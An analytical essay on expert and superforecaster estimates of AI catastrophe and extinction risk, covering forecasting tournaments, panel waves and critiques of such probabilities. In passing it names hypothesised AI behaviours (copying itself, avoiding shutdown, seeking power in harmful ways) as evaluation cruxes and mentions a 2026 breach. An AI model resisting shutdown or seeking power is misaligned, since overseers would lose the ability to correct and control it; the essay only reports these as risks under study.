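The experts were also unusual. Some 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Their study of the danger may have led them to join, or they may have become concerned after joining. Either way, the 3 per cent is a poor estimate of what AI experts in general believed in 2022.

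### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups of forecasters had expected too much improvement in climate technology and too little in AI.

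The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did. Four of the outcomes they forecast were high scores on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave these four outcomes a 25 per cent chance and superforecasters about 10 per cent. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

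The experts' greater accuracy on these four outcomes is weak evidence that they are also right about extinction. A general improvement in language models would raise all the scores together, so the four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four. Rapid progress also doesn't show that AI is dangerous. If a superforecaster thought such progress twice as likely in a world where AI eventually kills everyone as in one where it does not, observing it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.38 per cent to only about 0.76 per cent.

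We would need something like a hundred comparable cases to tell from results alone which group's forecast was better. If the true risk were 3 per cent, a hundred civilisations in our position would all survive only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 68 per cent if the risk were 0.38 per cent. We have only one civilisation, and both groups expected it to survive until 2100.

The errors about AI would matter more if superforecasters rated the risk as low mainly because they expected AI to remain weak. The institute's next project suggests that this was not their main reason.

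### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely and 11 who were seriously worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence about opinion in general. The institute could use the project to find out what the groups disagreed about and whether eight weeks of work would bring them to agreement.

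A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined as a population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future where machines keep billions of people comfortable but powerless would not count, although Carlsmith and Kulveit would probably call it a catastrophe.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The median worried participant's fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the project's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well, so laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for their failure to agree.

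The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent.

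An invented example shows why even a good question narrows the disagreement so little. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent, and would raise it to 26 per cent if evaluators found these abilities or lower it to 18 if they did not. A sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent, and would raise it to 1.1 per cent or lower it very slightly. These figures are consistent only if she gives the discovery a 25 per cent chance and he gives it a 1 per cent chance. If evaluators find nothing, the gap between the forecasters shrinks from 19.9 percentage points to 17.9. If they find the abilities, the gap grows to 24.9 because her estimate rises more than his. If the chance of discovery is halfway between their two estimates, the gap shrinks by about one point on average.

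The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most informative to the worried participants were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, and generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive. Neither side would have learned much from AI's much-discussed economic effects over the next few years. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is fairly close to what the sceptics asked for, although self-preservation played little part in it. Asking the same 22 people again would be informative.

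Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worried participants 88, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
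- how hard it would be, even for advanced AI, to kill every living person
- how well society would respond to the danger

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that large mammals often went extinct after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader who commented on the institute's summary thought this willingness followed from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that if this one could not persuade people chosen for their good forecasts, it was probably not good enough. That reply has some force, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions where assuming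 slow change usually works, so those records don't show whether they could recognise an exception.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low reported well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30 per cent chance and the worried participants 40. Widening the definition did not close the gap by itself. For an outcome only somewhat less extreme than an existential catastrophe, the sceptics' median was still 1 per cent and the worried participants' 32. Much of the remaining gap was therefore about timing. The worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread evenly over the thousand years, less than 3 points of it would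 fall before 2100. So a sceptic can take the danger seriously and still think that people have centuries to deal with it.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run until 2028. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can show how opinion changes. In each round, or wave, the institute asks new questions of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

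The first three waves showed no sign of the split people often describe between economists who are sceptical about AI and employees of AI companies who are excited about it. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8 per cent), when about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

However, experts in the same profession disagreed a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave a chance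 of at least 81 per cent, and the most cautious quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the panel returned to one of its original questions, how important AI is likely to be by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants answered using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 8, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10.

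Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved further up and 11 per cent further down. The scale measures importance, not benefit, so a forecaster who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to end civilisation could both choose level 10.

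In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

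Headlines can easily omit that condition. Combining the experts' median answers as if one person had given them produces only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (80 per cent of 50), and an even chance by about 2057. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the even-chance date for HLMI was 2042, although HLMI has to do every task, and more cheaply than people. A stricter definition should produce a later date, so the earlier one is probably due to who answered and how the researchers asked.

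The panel's short-range forecasts already look slow. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, at 80 per cent reliability, would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. In an earlier wave, only 23 per cent of experts expected AI to reach the top of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future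 of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

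| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Under rapid progress, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that danger to AI, compared with about 30 per cent under slow progress.

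These forecasts show that experts associate rapid progress with danger, but not how much danger rapid progress causes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent if countries are in an arms race and 1 per cent if they are not, whatever the pace of progress. A law that slowed research without ending the race would then not reduce the risk. But if nine in ten of the rapid futures involve a race, and only one in ten of the slow ones, the risk is 10 per cent in rapid futures (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1) and 2 per cent in slow ones (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1), as in the last column of the table.

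Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts. People who ask what will happen to the economy if the Democrats win an election want to know what a Democratic victory would *cause*, but a forecaster can answer correctly from what usually accompanies one. The bias could also run the other way. Rapid progress might be more likely if alignment proves easy, in which case the forecasts would understate the harm that speed does.

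In their written reasons, many panellists, optimists and pessimists alike, said that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This mismatch of pace is a reasonable argument, but the figures measure only how many people believe it and how strongly. The two scenarios differ both in how quickly AI advances and in how capable it is in 2030, so comparing them cannot separate the danger of speed from the danger of powerful machines.

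Combining the two forecasts into one overall risk also requires the probability of each scenario. The institute seemed to have measured this in Wave 1, when it reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent, which left about half for a moderate scenario. Treating those figures as probabilities would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 4 and 8 per cent, depending on how dangerous moderate progress is.

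But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how probable each scenario was. A panellist who was certain that 30 per cent would choose "rapid" should answer 30, and so should one who thought that result only slightly more likely than not. Another might see a 51 per cent chance of changes so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. That panellist could answer 51, the average share, or 100, the most likely share.

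The institute had a sensible reason for the wording, since no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", but the organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them best. After criticism from the blogger titotal and others, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to judge that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

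Some critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. The institute replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Panellists who disagree that much about the present may mean different things when they choose the same scenario.

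Another complaint came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the institute's blog post on Wave 5 left out nuance that was in the full report. The post was about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, so the company had a commercial interest in the answer.

Wave 9 also covered lesser harms. Panellists thought there was a 25 per cent chance that, under rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress, or $46 billion under slow progress. The median expert and superforecaster saw an even chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first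 public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered AI's potential benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. American life expectancy would reach 85 years by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. Annual economic growth in advanced economies would rise from about 2 per cent recently to 5 per cent under rapid progress. Yet experts expected average life satisfaction to barely change in either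 case.

The results of the two waves allow a rough comparison of the benefits and harms of rapid progress. If rapid progress saved 1.15 million people a year from those three diseases from 2030 to 2100, it would save about 80 million in total. If it also raised by 8 percentage points the chance that at least a tenth of some ten billion people would die, the expected deaths would also be at least 80 million. Both totals would be much larger if they included longer lives in general and the possibility of extinction. As with the harms, rapid progress may not be the cause of the benefits, since it might come mainly in futures that are richer for other reasons.

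### The figures side by side

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that the Delphi study found a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent, even if progress was rapid. The two studies used very different definitions. The table lists the harms roughly from the most severe to the least.

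| Harm from AI | Period | Study and respondents | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 2022 tournament: superforecasters; AI experts | 0.38%; 3% |
| Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | By 2100 | 2023 collaboration: sceptics; worried participants | 0.12%; 20% |
| Extinction, or similarly severe and lasting disempowerment | No date given | AI Impacts, 2024: AI researchers | 10% |
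| More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2022 tournament: superforecasters; AI experts | 2.1%; 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | LEAP Wave 9, experts: slow progress; rapid progress | 2%; 10% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being | Within 1,000 years | 2023 collaboration: sceptics; worried participants | 30%; 40% |
| More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | By late 2030 | Delphi study, experts on dangerous capabilities: no additional measures; pragmatic measures | 21.5%; 12% |
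| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | LEAP Wave 9: experts; superforecasters | 62%; 70% |

The Delphi figures are averages and the rest are medians. Superforecasters are far less worried about extinction than AI experts are, but they consider a major accident or attack slightly more likely than LEAP's experts do. They evidently take AI's risks seriously, but doubt that its failures will grow large enough to kill everyone.

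Different definitions don't fully explain why the estimates differ. LEAP's experts thought that if an event in the table's last row happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62 per cent gives about 15 per cent. Saeri and colleagues' figure for just one of their 24 risks was higher, at 21.5 per cent, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher and their threshold for money was the same. They also counted comparable harms and assumed no additional measures, which may account for some of the difference.

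The LEAP forecasts, 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress, are close to what superforecasters and AI experts respectively said in 2022 without any scenario. The adversarial collaboration suggests that the 2022 gap was not just about how fast each group expected AI to progress, since both sides there expected powerful AI this century and still disagreed more than a hundredfold about the probability of existential catastrophe.

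### Whether such probabilities deserve any weight

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land on earth within ten years. Nobody would take that number seriously without asking for evidence, and they argue that people should ask the same of probabilities of extinction by AI.

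They argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no set of earlier civilisations that built superhuman machines. Nobody has a theory of what advanced AI would do that is comparable to the laws of motion, which astronomers use to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact. Skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to extinction, because forecasters have never received feedback on predictions of that kind.

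The usual scoring methods also do little to discourage forecasters from exaggerating small risks. If the true chance of an event is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the expected penalty under the squared-error rule rises by only 0.000081. A forecaster could overstate every rare danger tenfold and still score very well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that one group's intuitions about the future do not provide one.

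A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities help identify the uncertainties that matter most, can be used alongside scenarios, and let others hold forecasters to account by tracking who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. The last point is a good defence of forecasts like LEAP's on METR's time horizon, which anyone can check at the end of the year. It does little to defend forecasts of extinction by 2100, because forecasters cannot build a track record on that question.

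In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to supply the missing evidence by collecting groups of past events that could serve as starting points for a forecast, while accepting that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. But the forecast then depends largely on which group is chosen, as it does with the lists of feared technologies and of encounters between unequal societies.

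People who take the danger very seriously can also distrust the forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50 per cent, but finds all the combined forecasts suspect and notes that some differ by more than a factor of ten. The writer trusts his own estimates more but admits they are poorly thought out, which gives nobody else a reason to adopt his figure.

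Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind such estimates and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty without a single probability, the simplest of which is a range. If a bag holds a hundred balls, of which 10 are red, 20 are black and the rest are of unknown colour, the chance of drawing a red one lies between 10 and 80 per cent. Saying "45 per cent" would hide that the colour of most of the balls is unknown. A range for the probability of human extinction from AI could be just as wide, and a minister would still have to decide what to do.

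Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore matters most for expensive policies. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and people consider its cost as bad as a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction. The rule is worth having only if the risk is above 0.5 per cent. On the tournament's figures, the AI experts should support it and the superforecasters should oppose it, and neither group can show that the other is wrong. If the cost were fifty times smaller, the threshold would fall to 0.01 per cent, and even the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration should support the rule.
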